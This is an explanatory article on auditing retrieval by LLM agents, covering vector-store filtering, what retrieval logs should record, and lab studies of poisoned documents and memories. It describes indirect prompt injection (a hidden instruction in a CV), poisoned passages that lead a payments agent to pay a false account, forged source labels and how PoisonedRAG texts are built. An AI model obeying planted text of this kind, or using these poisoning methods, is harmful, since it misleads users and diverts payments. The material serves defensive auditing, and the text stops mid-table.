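# Auditing what LLM agents retrieve: records, poisoned content and the evidence behind an output

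## How agents retrieve information and what an audit asks

A large language model (LLM) writes its answers using what it learned in training, which is stored in its weights, and the text it receives as input. Neither contains a company's current list of suppliers unless someone adds it. Developers therefore connect the model to a collection of documents and use software to fetch relevant passages when a question is asked. This is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). An agent is an LLM that software runs in a loop, with tools for searching and acting, so a fetched passage can lead to a payment or a deleted file as well as a written answer. The software around the model, called the harness, assembles the model's input and runs its tool calls, and it can record both.

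A retrieval audit starts with an agent's answer or action, and the aim is to identify the texts that contributed to it. The audit may follow a payment to the wrong account, or a customer's contract turning up in someone else's chat. Sometimes nothing has gone wrong yet, but a client wants to know whether the company could find out if it did. The audit depends heavily on what the harness saved while the agent was running, because the collection the agent searched may have changed since.

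In an invented example, a payments agent has to settle an invoice and searches a database for the supplier's bank account. The database holds four passages on the subject. Passage A gives the correct account. B and C are poisoned texts that give a false one, and someone put them there so that a search would return them and mislead the model. D belongs to a different company that keeps its data in the same database. The agent reads B, C and A, and sends the payment to the false account.

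### From document to output

A passage enters the system at ingestion, when software copies documents out of a shared drive or a mailbox and extracts their plain text. Extraction discards colours, so it can reveal text that was hidden from human readers. OWASP's *LLM08:2025 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses*, an entry in a list of security risks from the non-profit Open Worldwide Application Security Project, describes a CV with an instruction to recommend the candidate, written in white text on a white background. A human screener doesn't see the instruction, but the model that later reads the extracted text follows it. Security researchers use the term indirect prompt injection for instructions hidden in material that the model reads as data.

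The software then cuts each document into chunks, which it stores and retrieves as single units. If a supplier's letter gives an account number in one paragraph and the date the account closed in the next, and the software cuts between them, a search can return the number without the date.

Next, an embedding model turns each chunk into a list of numbers, called its embedding, so that similar texts get nearby lists. *向量資料庫與 Embedding 的安全議題* (Eric, 2026), a post on a Taiwanese developer forum, reports a small experiment that used lists of 768 numbers, none of which has a readable meaning by itself. An embedding service may shorten an over-long chunk without warning, so the numbers represent only part of the text. Eric switched that behaviour off for the experiment.

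A vector store keeps the embeddings, along with an identifier for each chunk and labels such as its source, version and tenant. A tenant is a customer or group whose data must be kept separate from other tenants' data in a shared store. The store holds a derived copy, which can remain after the original is removed. In an earlier experiment in the same series, Eric withdrew a contaminated document and found that the model kept reading its contents as long as nobody rebuilt the collection.

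When a question arrives, the same embedding model turns it into a list of numbers. The server uses the user's verified identity to determine which chunks the search may consider, and filters out the rest. The store compares the question's embedding with those of the remaining chunks and returns the k most similar, known as the top k. In the payments case k is 3, and the similarity scores are 0.88 for D, 0.86 for B, 0.84 for C and 0.78 for A. The filter excludes D, so the search returns B, C and A.

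Developers can easily get the order of these operations wrong. Software that searches everything and filters afterwards retrieves D, B and C, removes D, and passes B and C to the model. The model receives no other tenant's text, but it doesn't receive the one true account either. Eric warns of this shortfall and of a subtler leak. Because D was included in the ranking, a user who watches the number of results, the response time or the gaps between scores may learn that D exists.

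The harness now builds the model's input. It joins the chunks to the developer's instructions, the user's request, the conversation so far and the tool descriptions, and may drop, shorten, reorder or summarise them. The model receives the result as one string of tokens, the units in which it reads and writes. Eric (2026) explains in *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 全覽* that this string has no difference in type between a developer's instruction and a sentence from a retrieved document. The model's output may be an answer for the user or, as here, a tool call that moves money.

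### Why a high score is neither truth nor permission

The usual measure of similarity is the cosine. For a query embedding q and a chunk embedding d, each a list of n numbers,

cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (‖q‖ ‖d‖) = Σ qᵢdᵢ / (√Σqᵢ² × √Σdᵢ²)

with the sums running over i from 1 to n. The result is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors: 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they stand at right angles, −1 if they point in opposite directions. Length drops out. With two numbers instead of 768, q = (3, 4) and d = (4, 3) give 24/25, or 0.96, and doubling d to (8, 6) gives 48/50, which is 0.96 again.

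The formula's only inputs are two lists of numbers. A letter giving the true account number and one giving a false number can be identical except for those digits, so their embeddings will probably be close together. An attacker who can guess the question may be able to outscore the genuine letter with a text that repeats the question's wording. The formula also has no term for who is asking. In the payments case, D scores highest, perhaps because the other company wrote a fuller note on the same supplier. That makes D relevant, but it doesn't give anyone outside that company permission to read it.

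Top-k selection returns a fixed number of chunks, with no minimum standard for how well they match the query. With k = 1, the store returns its best chunk even if the match is poor. Raising k brings in more of the relevant material but also gives a poisoned text more chances to be retrieved.

Retrieval systems need a separate source of permissions, which is often missing. Wiz's *OWASP LLM top 10* notes that standard chatbot interfaces do not pass data permissions down to the vector layer, so an organisation has to attach access rules to its documents before any ranking happens. Labelling every chunk with a tenant's name keeps tenants' data separate only if the server enforces a filter on those labels for every query.

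Eric's experiment tests access and content separately. The query is how many days a customer on a certain plan has to request a refund. Tenant Alpha's genuine policy gives 30 days, an unapproved text in Alpha's own collection gives 180, and tenant Beta's policy gives 365. The 180-day and 365-day texts were deliberately worded to resemble the query. With k = 1 and no filter, Beta's policy ranked first with a score of 0.805, against 0.716 for Alpha's genuine policy. The tenant filter returned the genuine policy to first place, but it did not exclude the unapproved text, which carried Alpha's own label. When that text was in the collection, it ranked first with 0.783.

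The experiment produced twenty answers, five for each of four scenarios. The five answers in each scenario rest on the same retrieval, so the experiment gives only four retrieval results, too few to estimate how often attacks succeed. These results do show that filtering by tenant and checking content are separate tasks, and that text simply imitating a question can rank above the correct answer.

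Eric ranked the chunks twice, once by exact calculation and once with Qdrant, a vector store, and continued only if both methods returned the same chunk with scores within 0.00001 of each other. That check is easy with a handful of texts, but large stores commonly search an approximate index, which gives up some accuracy for speed. An auditor who repeats a search months later may therefore get a different list, even if nobody has added or removed documents.

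### What agents add

In the simplest form of RAG, the software searches once, using the user's question as the query, and then the model answers. In an agent, the model writes its own queries. If the user types only "settle this invoice", the model might search the vector store for "current bank details" and the supplier's name. An auditor who has the user's request but not the model's query cannot tell what the agent was looking for or repeat the search.

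Agents also base new searches on what they have already found. If k had been 1 in the payments case, the agent would have read only B, and a cautious agent might then have searched for B's account number to check it. C contains that number and A does not, so C would probably have ranked first and looked like independent confirmation. B would have shaped the second query, but a log of the second search alone would give no reason to suspect this.

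Many agents also keep a memory of notes that the model writes during one run and the harness retrieves in later ones. Suppose the payments agent saves a note that this supplier uses the false account. Next month it retrieves the note and pays that account again without searching the document collection, so deleting B and C in the meantime would not prevent the second payment. The record of that payment would contain the agent's own note and nothing that looks hostile. To trace the second payment back to B and C, an auditor has to know in which run the model wrote the note and what it had read by then.

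OWASP's Top 10 for Agentic Applications, dated December 2025, has an entry for attacks on this part of the system, "Memory & Context Poisoning" (ASI06). According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), the agentic list covers models as actors with tools and with memories that last between sessions, whereas OWASP's older Top 10 for LLM Applications treats the model as a component inside an application. Vectorize's *OWASP ASI06* (2026), an explainer from a company that sells memory software for agents, lists RAG stores, vector databases, conversation history and shared context among the places where an attacker can plant content. Planted content survives restarts, and it survives redeployment of the agent if nobody wipes the store. It can take effect weeks later, and an unrelated interaction may trigger it. A company that discards its logs after two weeks may therefore lose the record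 of the planting before anyone notices the damage.

### The OWASP category and its advice on logs

The Top 10 for LLM Applications covers retrieval under "Vector and Embedding Weaknesses". This entry ranked eighth in the 2025 edition (LLM08:2025) and ninth (LLM09:2026) in the edition OWASP (2026) released in August, whose ranking takes some account of recorded incidents.

OWASP's 2025 entry lists five risks. Poor access controls may let the model retrieve and disclose data that the user has no right to see. Information may leak between groups that share a vector database. Under the same heading, the entry includes contradictions between sources, or between a retrieved text and what the model learned in training. Embedding inversion recovers much of a text from its embedding. Data poisoning adds misleading material to the collection, maliciously or accidentally. The fifth risk, which seems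 milder than the others, is that retrieval may change the model's manner, so that someone overwhelmed by student debt gets correct repayment advice but no sympathy.

According to Eric, the 2026 entry names six risks. Leakage between tenants, embedding inversion and poisoning at retrieval time carry over in substance. Retrieval jamming is planting texts that keep the system from giving a useful answer, and membership inference is finding out whether a particular document is in the collection. The last risk is the poisoning of semantic caches and of deduplication, the step that discards near-identical texts. A semantic cache answers a new question with the saved answer to a similar one, without calling the model. A cached answer therefore has no retrieval of its own to examine, and an auditor has to find the earlier run that produced it.

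Invicti describes the scope of the entry as unchanged. This is fair to the entry's subject but not to its list of attacks. Jamming, membership inference and cache poisoning are not among the five risks of 2025, and the 2025 concern about sympathy is not among the six attacks of 2026. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, a summary produced in partnership with OWASP, relates the category to AI memory and semantic search as well as to RAG. It adds that attackers may be able to infer information about other customers' documents even where authentication is in place. The side channels around chunk D are one way this could happen. The 2026 remedy, as Eric reports it, fits this risk because it puts the tenant's limits inside the index query and has the server verify them, instead of filtering the results afterwards.

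A diagram in the 2026 edition classes the category as an amplifier. Eric explains that amplifiers turn an attacker's small success into a serious one, but usually do not start the attack. Retrieval also appears in the 2026 entry on hidden context. According to Invicti's summary, the material that users may be able to extract from a model's input includes policy text retrieved by a RAG system.

Most of OWASP's 2025 advice aims at prevention: access controls built into the vector store, validation of documents and their sources, and review of data combined from several places. In the remaining item, OWASP tells organisations to "maintain detailed immutable logs of retrieval activities" so that they can detect suspicious behaviour and respond promptly. OWASP gives this advice in a single sentence and does not specify which details to log. Making a log immutable protects it against later changes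 but does not ensure that it is complete, and a log designed to raise an alarm may lack what an investigator needs afterwards.

More specifically, Eric recommends that for each query the server record the identifiers, sources and tenants of the selected chunks before passing their content to the model. In the payments case, that log would show B, C and A, all under the right tenant. Nothing in it would look wrong, even though the run sent money to a thief.

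### Stored, retrieved, exposed, influential

A log of this kind shows that a search returned certain chunks. Auditors may want to know any of four things about a text, and it is easy to mistake evidence of one for evidence of another. Storage means the text was in the collection, or in a memory, at the time of the run. Retrieval means a search returned it. Exposure means it was in the model's input when the model produced the output being audited. Influence is how that output differed from what the model would have produced without the text.

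| Chunk | Content | Similarity | Stored | Retrieved | Exposed | Influence on the payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | Another tenant's text | 0.88 | Yes | No | No | None |
| B | False account | 0.86 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Likely; needs a comparison |
| C | False account | 0.84 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Likely; needs a comparison |
| A | True account | 0.78 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not enough to prevent the error |

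D shows that a text can be stored without being retrieved. Establishing that a text was stored is also harder than it looks, because the store may have changed since. If the attacker deletes B and C after the payment, an auditor who inspects the store the next day will find only two texts, neither of which gives the false account.

The model may never be exposed to a chunk that the search retrieved, because the harness assembles the input and may leave some chunks out. Suppose the input has room for only two chunks and the harness drops the lowest-ranked one, A, which contains the true account. The log shows that the search returned A, but the model never received it. An investigator who relies on the log will conclude that the model received the true account and chose the false one, and will try to fix the model, even though the fault was in how the harness assembled the input.

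Exposure, in turn, does not establish influence. The false account may also have appeared on the invoice, in which case the agent could have paid it without B or C. If B and C did cause the payment, removing only one of them may change nothing, because the other still contains the same account. An investigator who tests the chunks one at a time could therefore wrongly conclude that neither influenced the payment.

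A document can influence an output even if the model never receives it. If the software filters after the search instead of before, D takes one of the three places and pushes out A, the true account. The filter then removes D, so the model receives the false account without A to weigh against it.

A retrieval record stores the details of one retrieval call: who made the request, what the search covered, what came back and what the harness passed on. A good record can show whether an item was retrieved and, if it extends to the final input, whether the model was exposed to it. Establishing influence requires an experiment in which someone runs the model again on the same input without B and C to see which account it pays. This is possible only if the harness kept the input as the model received it.

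## What a retrieval record must contain

To explain the payment to the false account, an auditor traces it back to the model's input, then to the search, and then to the stored texts. The harness and the search server have to save the details that connect these stages.

### The search and its results

The time of a search lets an auditor compare the search with the history of the collection. If someone added B on Tuesday morning, no earlier search can have returned it. A run identifier and a step number connect the search to the payment. Without them, an auditor who finds two searches for the supplier's bank details in the same minute cannot tell which came before the payment, or whether both belonged to the same run. Clock times may not show the order, because two servers' clocks can differ by more than the time between two steps.

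The record needs to identify both the user and the agent. Agents often connect to a store through one service account, so the store's own log may attribute every search to that account. If D had appeared in the results, an auditor would need to know who the user was, because staff at one company are allowed to see D, while showing it to staff at another would be a leak. The agent's identity and version show which software and instructions were running, and therefore which other runs may have the same fault.

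The software may search for text quite different from what the user typed. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes how software may reword a question, split it into parts, add related terms, or have a model write an imagined answer and search for texts that resemble it. In the payments case, an imagined answer would contain an invented account number, and only a record of the exact text searched would show that this number was in the query.

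Document D may be missing from the results because the server filtered it out, because it scored too low, or because it wasn't in the store that day. To help distinguish these cases, the record should include the filter the server actually applied and whether it was applied before or after ranking, since the name of the intended policy doesn't establish either. The record should also include k, the maximum number of results, and any minimum score.

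A search that finds nothing needs an entry too. *A Picture of Agentic Search* (2026), which describes a dataset of searches made by agents, logs empty results as legitimate events. Suppose the payments agent looked for a notice of changed bank details and found none. That search helps explain why it went ahead, but if the log left out empty results, it would look as if the agent had never searched.

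The collection name narrows down where a text could have come from, and the index version identifies the state of the collection at the time of the search. The embedding model version is needed to interpret the scores, because 0.86 from one model is not comparable with 0.86 from another. Without these versions, an auditor who repeats a search and gets a different result cannot tell whether the store has changed or the original record is wrong.

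For each returned chunk, the record needs an identifier, a hash of the text, a score and a rank. A hash is a short value computed from a text. SHA-256, a common method, produces a 32-byte hash from a text of any length, and changing a single digit of an account number changes the hash. The auditor uses the identifier to find the text and the hash to check that it is the same text the search returned. Without scores and ranks, the auditor would not know that both false texts had outranked the true one.

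Many systems reorder the results with a second model, a reranker, which reads the query and a chunk together. The sample code in *Agentic Large Language Models* fetches 200 candidates for an answer that uses 8 chunks by default. The reranker could move a poisoned chunk from 150th place to the top, and an investigator who had only the final 8 might attribute its high rank to the embeddings. So the record needs the reranker's version and each final chunk's rank before and after reranking.

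### What reached the model

To establish exposure as well as retrieval, the record must also cover the input that the harness assembled, including which chunks it contained, in what order, where the harness cut them, and what text replaced any that it summarised. The dataset in *A Picture of Agentic Search* captures document identifiers before the software wraps the documents' text and passes it to the model, so its document lists are evidence only of retrieval. If an agent condenses its findings in a separate step, the dataset also keeps that step's output.

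Suppose the harness cuts every chunk at 500 characters, and the account number in A starts at character 620. A is then listed as included, but the model never received the true account number. Summaries are harder to check. A summary of B and C might report that two letters confirm the account but omit that both came from the same unknown sender. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) cites a test in which software that condensed an agent's context kept, on average, only 17% of users' constraints. The order of the retrieved content also matters, because the model's output can depend on it and anyone who reruns the model has to reproduce it.

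The simplest way to cover all of this is to save the final input exactly as the harness sent it. *ragR* (2026), an R package for building and assessing RAG systems, does this. Each of its log entries contains the question, the final prompt, the answer, the collection, the identifiers and full texts of the retrieved chunks, the names of the chat and embedding models, and a timestamp. This is enough to establish what the model was shown for a single question. The entries don't include the user, filter, index version or score. ragR's users can probably manage without these because they are comparing RAG configurations, but a payments department could not.

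Even the exact input may be an incomplete record if the server kept state from earlier text. Servers that run models keep a KV cache of intermediate results for text they have already processed, so that they don't have to compute them again. Shah and Kathrotia cite an experiment on seven families of open-weight models in which the server kept this cached state after the harness had abandoned a line of work. The cached state changed a protected decision in 25 of 63 audited cases, although the discarded text was absent from the request. Shah and Kathrotia expect the problem mainly in sessions where the server holds state from turn to turn. For such sessions, the record also needs the cache and session identifiers, which some commercial services do not reveal.

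### Why an identifier is not enough

Suppose that after the payment the attacker edits B and C to give the true account instead of deleting them. A log that records only identifiers correctly lists B, C and A. The auditor opens all three, finds the true account in each, and concludes that the model invented the false one.

Legitimate maintenance can cause the same confusion. *A corrective agentic hybrid RAG and an operations-grounded evaluation* (2026) describes a search system for a scientific facility. The system builds each chunk's identifier from the name of its source and a number, so a manual's seventh chunk would be "manual_chunk_7". If the numbers follow the order of the text and someone adds a page at the front, re-indexing gives that identifier to a different passage. The schema requires a title, an author and a creation time for every chunk, but not a version number or content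 hash.

A version number lets an auditor recover the retrieved text only if someone has kept the old versions. Sulpovar, Konsynski and colleagues (2026), in *ContextNest*, point out that when a document changes, a standard RAG pipeline embeds it again and may overwrite the earlier chunks. Their remedy, also called ContextNest, is a specification for document collections that keeps a numbered history of every document. The history stores some versions in full and the others as lists of changes, with a hash for each. The collection also has numbered checkpoints, and a document reference ending in "@12" always resolves to the version that was current at checkpoint 12.

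ContextNest versions whole documents, but agents usually read chunks, so an auditor also needs the chunking settings or each chunk's start and end positions. Alternatively, the record can include a hash of each chunk exactly as the search returned it. The software then has to hash the same bytes every time, because a changed line ending changes the hash even if every word is the same.

### Why repeating the search may give other results

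Repeating a search with the saved query and filters does not reliably show what the agent saw. The clearest case is when the attacker has since deleted B and C. The repeated search will then put A first, and the agent will appear to have had the right account at the top of its list.

Adding documents to an index also changes what a query retrieves. Wang and Tallent (2025), in *On The Reproducibility Limitations of RAG Systems*, built indexes of about 7,920 documents, ran 100 queries, added about 1,980 documents and ran the same queries again. On average, about 80% of the original top 50 documents stayed in the top 50. For one type of index, this share ranged from 64% to 92% across queries. The documents that stayed kept their relative order in every case, so the new documents had displaced the others.

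The 80% survival rate depends on how much the collection grew. The added documents made up a fifth of the enlarged collection and took about a fifth of the places, as expected if they were as relevant as the old ones. A store that grew by 1% would normally lose far fewer results. But a single text written to match a particular query can displace a result. In the payments case, one new text scoring above 0.78 would remove A from a repeated search, and the auditor would wrongly conclude that the agent had never retrieved the true account.

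Changing the embedding model has a larger effect. Wang and Tallent tested three models on the same 5,000 documents and 100 queries, using exact search so that only the model varied. Any two models shared 43% to 54% of their top 50 documents and ranked the shared documents quite differently. Changing only a model's numerical precision mattered much less. For one model, moving from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers shifted embeddings by a distance of about 0.0006. If embeddings have length 1, shifts of that size in both the query and a chunk can change their cosine score by little more than 0.001, far too little to rank C (0.84) above B (0.86).

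The evidence is less settled on whether approximate search returns the same results each time. An exact search compares the query with every embedding. HNSW, a widely used approximate method, links each embedding to some of its neighbours and follows these links towards the query, so it checks only part of the collection and can miss a good match. The links depend on random choices and on the order in which documents were added. Wang and Tallent nevertheless got identical results across five runs of every index they tested, including HNSW, although they rebuilt the index for each run. Sulpovar and colleagues ran 50 queries repeatedly on 1,060 documents and found that an HNSW system returned varying sets of documents for 80% of the queries.

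They measured agreement by Jaccard similarity, the number of documents that two result sets share divided by the number that appear in either. It averaged 0.611 and fell to 0.210 in the worst case. For two lists of equal length, 0.611 means that about three quarters of the documents match, and 0.210 that about a third do. This variation is surprisingly large for a collection small enough to search exactly. The lead author works at PromptOwl, a company with an interest in alternatives to ordinary retrieval.

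The two findings can both be right. Wang and Tallent fixed the random seeds and the number of processing threads, and reused stored embeddings, while Sulpovar and colleagues used production parameters they describe as realistic. Approximate search can therefore be repeated exactly under controlled conditions, but an auditor cannot assume that a company's production system ran under such conditions. The company can check in advance whether its searches are repeatable by rerunning a few hundred saved queries and comparing the results.

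### What to store, and how much space it takes

Consider a system that makes a million retrieval calls a day, each returning ten chunks of 2 kB. Copying the full text into every record takes

10 × 2 kB × 1,000,000 = 20 GB a day.

Saving a 32-byte hash for each chunk takes

10 × 32 bytes × 1,000,000 = 0.32 GB a day,

plus one copy of each version of each text. If the collection has a million chunks and 1% of them change daily, the copies take 2 GB at the start and 0.02 GB a day after that. Over a year, full text comes to 7.3 TB, and hashes with a versioned text store to about 0.13 TB.

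The third option is to copy the whole index at intervals. An embedding of 768 numbers at 4 bytes each takes about 3 kB, so a copy of a million chunks with their embeddings takes up about 5 GB, not counting the index's internal links.

| What is saved | Space in a year | What an auditor can do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full text in every record | 7.3 TB | Read what the search returned, even if the store is gone | Many copies of sensitive text |
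| Hashes and a versioned text store | 0.13 TB | Read what the search returned | Useless if the text store loses a version |
| Daily index snapshots | 1.9 TB | Rerun searches with other filters or a larger k | Misses texts added and removed between snapshots |

Hashes with a versioned store look like the best default, but they save space only when an agent retrieves the same chunks repeatedly. An agent that searches live web pages may rarely see the same text twice, so the store could grow almost as fast as full-text records would. Summaries have the same problem because a model writes a new one each time. The 0.32 GB figure excludes the identifiers, scores and other fields, and it doubles if the software writes hashes in the usual hexadecimal notation, which uses 64 characters for 32 bytes.

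A text cannot be recovered from its hash. If the attacker deletes B and no copy survives, the hash proves only that the search returned something that is no longer there. The versioned store must therefore keep texts that the live collection has deleted. Snapshots contain texts but do not record which ones a particular search returned, so they are most useful as a supplement, for instance to find out whether D would have ranked first without the filter.

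Hashing also reduces the storage needed to save the final input. An agent usually resends most of its conversation to the model at each step. The harness can store each message and chunk once, then save an ordered list of their hashes and a hash of the complete input for every step. The auditor rebuilds the input from the stored pieces and checks that its hash matches.

### What OpenTelemetry's conventions record

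OpenTelemetry is an open project that defines common formats for the records software produces as it runs. Its basic record, the span, describes one operation, such as a search, and includes start and end times and identifiers that link it to the rest of the run. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* defines a span for retrieval. The table lists the retrieval span's main attributes, along with fields an auditor would want that are missing from *Gen AI*, the project's list of attributes for generative AI.

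| Detail | Status in the conventions |
|---|---|
| Name of the operation | Required |
| Identifier of the data source | Required where applicable |
| Name of the model | Required if available |
| top_k | Recommended |
| Text of the query | Opt-in |
| Returned documents, with identifiers and scores | Opt-in |
| Filters, index version, content hashes, reranking | No attribute |

Software leaves out an opt-in attribute unless the operator switches it on. A company that follows the convention and accepts every default will therefore record that the payments agent searched the supplier collection at 09:14, but not the query or any mention of B, C or A. Even top_k is ambiguous. The convention describes it as a sampling setting for text generation, but on a retrieval span it presumably means the number of chunks.

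The model's input and the arguments and results of tool calls are also opt-in. An operator who turns on input capture gets the messages in the order the software sent them. This is good evidence of exposure unless the logging software has shortened the messages, which the convention allows. Content capture is off by default because prompts and answers are large and often sensitive. Where volume or sensitivity is a concern, OpenTelemetry recommends that production systems store the content separately and put references to it on the spans. This is close to the arrangement of hashes and a text store, but the document doesn't yet specify a common format for the references and marks it "TODO".

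Operators often keep only a sample of their spans to save money. A one percent sample may be enough to find slow searches, but an auditor needs the span from a particular payment, which the sample may omit. The convention partly addresses this by recommending that any function for uploading content run even if the system discards the span.

All of this is still provisional. Version 1.40 of the conventions added the retrieval span, according to the database company Greptime (2026). OpenTelemetry tells existing AI logging software that uses version 1.36 or earlier not to change its default output, so a company with older software may have no standard retrieval spans until someone changes a setting. In June 2026 the project moved the AI conventions to their own repository, and OpenTelemetry's *Moved* notice now replaces the old page. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, reports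 that they are marked "Development" in the new repository and had no official release by August 21.

OpenInference is a second vocabulary for these records. Since May 2026, Phoenix, a tool for viewing them, has automatically translated OpenTelemetry's attributes into OpenInference, according to Arize's *OTel GenAI Semantic Convention Auto-Conversion* (2026). The translation covers retrieved documents, but it cannot restore a query or document list that the operator never set the system to record.

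A specification can show that software is able to record something in a common form, but not that companies do record it, and there is little direct evidence of whether they do. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 435 works on agents with lasting memory and found that researchers focus more on accumulating and retrieving information than on governing it. Its pilot also identified governance fields that current memory software does not expose. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study that ran existing agent logs through a program that checks rules about sequences of actions. Because the logs never included timestamps and rarely included approvals, general rules flagged 29.3% of harmless runs. The logs came from benchmarks, so they show what researchers thought worth saving, which may differ from what a bank saves.

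### A record for long-running agents

Shah and Kathrotia, who work at Google, propose a more demanding format. They divide an agent's information among four places: the model's current context, the run's history, the persistent memory, and the outside environment. The harness writes a record whenever it moves information between these places or rewrites it. This covers eight kinds of operation, including reading a tool's result, assembling the context, condensing it, writing to memory, and acting.

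Each record has six groups of fields:

1. The type of operation, the session and step, a timestamp, and the hash of the previous record, which makes later alterations detectable.
2. The component that acted, the person or organisation responsible, and the approval in force, including how many times the agent has used it.
3. Identifiers and hashes of the texts that went in, with labels for how trustworthy and how confidential each one is.
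4. The same details for the texts that came out, with pointers to any full content kept elsewhere.
5. The checks that the harness ran and their results, the user's standing constraints, and details specific to the operation.
6. For actions and for undoing them, identifiers that tie the state of the environment, transcript and memory to the state of the model server.

The harness writes these records because the model may misreport what it read or why it acted. The harness must also take a text's source label from the tool call that produced the text, never from the text itself. Otherwise B could begin with "Source: verified supplier register" and gain a trusted label. In the replay study above, one planted line defeated a simple source check in most of the runs that the check would otherwise have flagged.

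The measured overhead is small. Shah and Kathrotia timed 20,000 operations and found a median of 12.5 to 22.1 microseconds per record for seven of the eight record types. The median was 81.6 microseconds for the eighth, condensing the context, because the harness must compare identifiers before and after. Average record sizes ranged from 421 to 711 bytes by type, so a thousand records take up about half a megabyte. They estimate that a million runs of that size a day would produce half a terabyte.

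These figures exclude the full texts, and any check that needs a model adds the time and cost of a model call. They also seem low for retrieval. Ten SHA-256 hashes in hexadecimal take 640 characters, which is more than the average record for reading a tool's result (421 bytes) or assembling the context (499 bytes). A search that returns ten chunks would therefore need a larger record than those in the test.

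To measure how much the extra fields help, Shah and Kathrotia carried out 240 multi-step runs, half of them harmless and half with a fault they had inserted. The faults included hidden instructions with a forged source, lost constraints, and an approval that the agent reused after an undo.

| Records available | Faults detected | Harmless runs flagged | Faulty step identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenTelemetry AI spans | 23.3% | 35.0% | 10.8% |
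| Tool calls only | 16.7% | 0% | 16.7% |
| New format, checks without a model | 91.7% | 0% | 91.7% |
| New format, complete | 98.3% | 0% | 98.3% |

Removing the identifiers, hashes and labels in groups 3 and 4 reduced the last figure from 98.3% to 48.3%, the largest drop of any removal tested. This is good evidence that an auditor needs to know which text went into which step. The 98.3% is less informative, because the same researchers designed the format and chose the faults, and each fault occurred at a point that the format covers. They acknowledge that production systems still need broader testing.

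None of the fault types was a poisoned search result competing with a true one. The format also has no named fields for filters, index version, embedding model, scores or ranks. A payments company would have to add these itself, and could put them with the operation-specific details in group 5. The query would appear among the arguments of the search call.

### The full record of the payment

Put together, the record of the payments search might look like this. The values are invented and the hashes shortened.

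| Field | Saved value |
|---|---|
| Time | 12 November 2026, 09:14:03.218 UTC |
| Run and step | Run 7f3a, step 4; hash of previous record e09c… |
| User and tenant | Accounts clerk 218, tenant North |
| Agent | Payments agent, version 3.2 |
| User's request | "Settle this invoice" |
| Query as searched | "current bank details" with the supplier's name; no rewriting after the model wrote it |
| Filter | Tenant = North, applied before ranking |
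| Search settings | k = 3; no minimum score; exact search |
| Collection and index | Supplier documents, index version 1182 |
| Embedding model | Name and version; 768 numbers per chunk |
| Rank 1 | B, version 1, hash 41d7…, score 0.86 |
| Rank 2 | C, version 1, hash a3f0…, score 0.84 |
| Rank 3 | A, version 6, hash 5c92…, score 0.78 |
| Reranking | None |
| Passed to the model | B, C, A, in that order, each complete |
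| Complete input | Hash d86b…, with an ordered list of its parts |
| Model | Name, version and generation settings |
| Output | Tool call 5: payment to the false account |

The auditor starts from tool call 5 and finds the input that produced it. The auditor then retrieves the input's parts from the text store and uses the hash d86b… to confirm that they make up the input exactly as the harness sent it. The stored copies of B and C contain the false account, even if someone has since edited or deleted those documents in the live collection. The text store's entries for B and C should also show who supplied them and when, which the search record does not. If the agent's answer had cited its sources as "document 1" and "document 2", the record would also need to map those labels to B and C.

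The filter and the index version explain why D does not appear, and the auditor could confirm this by rerunning the search without the filter on a snapshot of version 1182. The record shows that the agent was exposed to B and C, and it preserves the input needed for a rerun without them.

Any note that the agent saves about the false account needs its own record. In Shah and Kathrotia's format, a memory-write record contains the identifiers and hashes of the texts behind the entry and the identity of whatever wrote it. They add that a company must keep the relevant part of the run's history for as long as the memory exists. An auditor of a later payment can use the note's hash to find its memory-write record, and from there trace the note to B and C.

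## Laboratory experiments with poisoned documents and memories

The payment record shows that B and C were in the model's input, but not how often texts like them succeed. Researchers estimate this by planting false texts in a collection they control and counting how often a search returns the texts and how often the model repeats their claims.

### The two conditions for a successful attack

Many later experiments build on an attack that Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, described formally. Their attacker can add a few texts to a collection, but cannot read the rest of it or query the model that answers from it. The attacker chooses a question Q and a false answer R, and writes a text P that must meet two conditions:

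P ∈ top-k(Q, D ∪ Γ)  (retrieval condition)

LLM(Q, P) = R  (generation condition)

D is the original collection and Γ is the set of texts the attacker adds. The first condition means that a search for Q returns P among its k results. The second means that the model answers R when P is the only text it receives. The conditions can conflict, because a text that only repeats the question will rank high but contains no answer.

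Zou and colleagues therefore built each text from two parts, P = S + I. GPT-4 wrote I, a false passage of about 30 words, and rewrote it until a model given only I gave the false answer, which took fewer than three attempts on average. S makes the text resemble the question. An attacker who knows nothing about the retriever (the model that computes the embeddings) uses the question's wording as S. An attacker with a copy of the retriever can calculate changes to S that raise the similarity score.

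They tested the attack on three public question sets. Natural Questions and HotpotQA draw on 2.7 million and 5.2 million Wikipedia passages, and MS MARCO draws on 8.8 million web passages. For each of 100 questions per set, they added five poisoned texts and retrieved five results. PaLM 2, a Google model from 2023, gave the attacker's answer to 97%, 99% and 91% of the questions, even though the attacker had no access to the retriever. Across all eight models they tried, the attack's success rate ranged from 88% to 99%.

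They also tested the parts separately, which shows why both conditions matter. These are the results for Natural Questions:

| What each of the five texts contained | Poisoned share of the top five | Questions answered falsely |
|---|---|---|
| The question's wording | 100% | 3% |
| The false passage | 48% | 69% |
| Both | 96% | 97% |

On HotpotQA, the false passage alone did as well as the combination because it already resembled the question closely enough to take nearly all five places.

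### What the high success rates depend on

The five poisoned texts for each question made up about two in every million texts in the Natural Questions collection, but poisoned texts made up 96% of what the search returned, so PaLM 2 received almost no true evidence. When Zou and colleagues retrieved 50 texts instead of five, about a tenth were poisoned, and the attack's success rate on HotpotQA fell from 99% to 41%.

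In *Prevented is Not Protected*, Dahal and Xiong (2026) re-ran the attack with one or five poisoned texts per question, using Llama 3 8B, a small model from 2024. They also generated answers from the clean collection, and again after removing the poisoned texts from the model's input.

| Answers out of 100 | HotpotQA, one text | HotpotQA, five texts | Natural Questions, one text | Natural Questions, five texts |
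|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contain the false answer | 60 | 96 | 64 | 92 |
| Also lacked it before the attack | 46 | 79 | 62 | 90 |
| Also lost it when the poisoned texts were removed | 45 | 74 | 60 | 87 |

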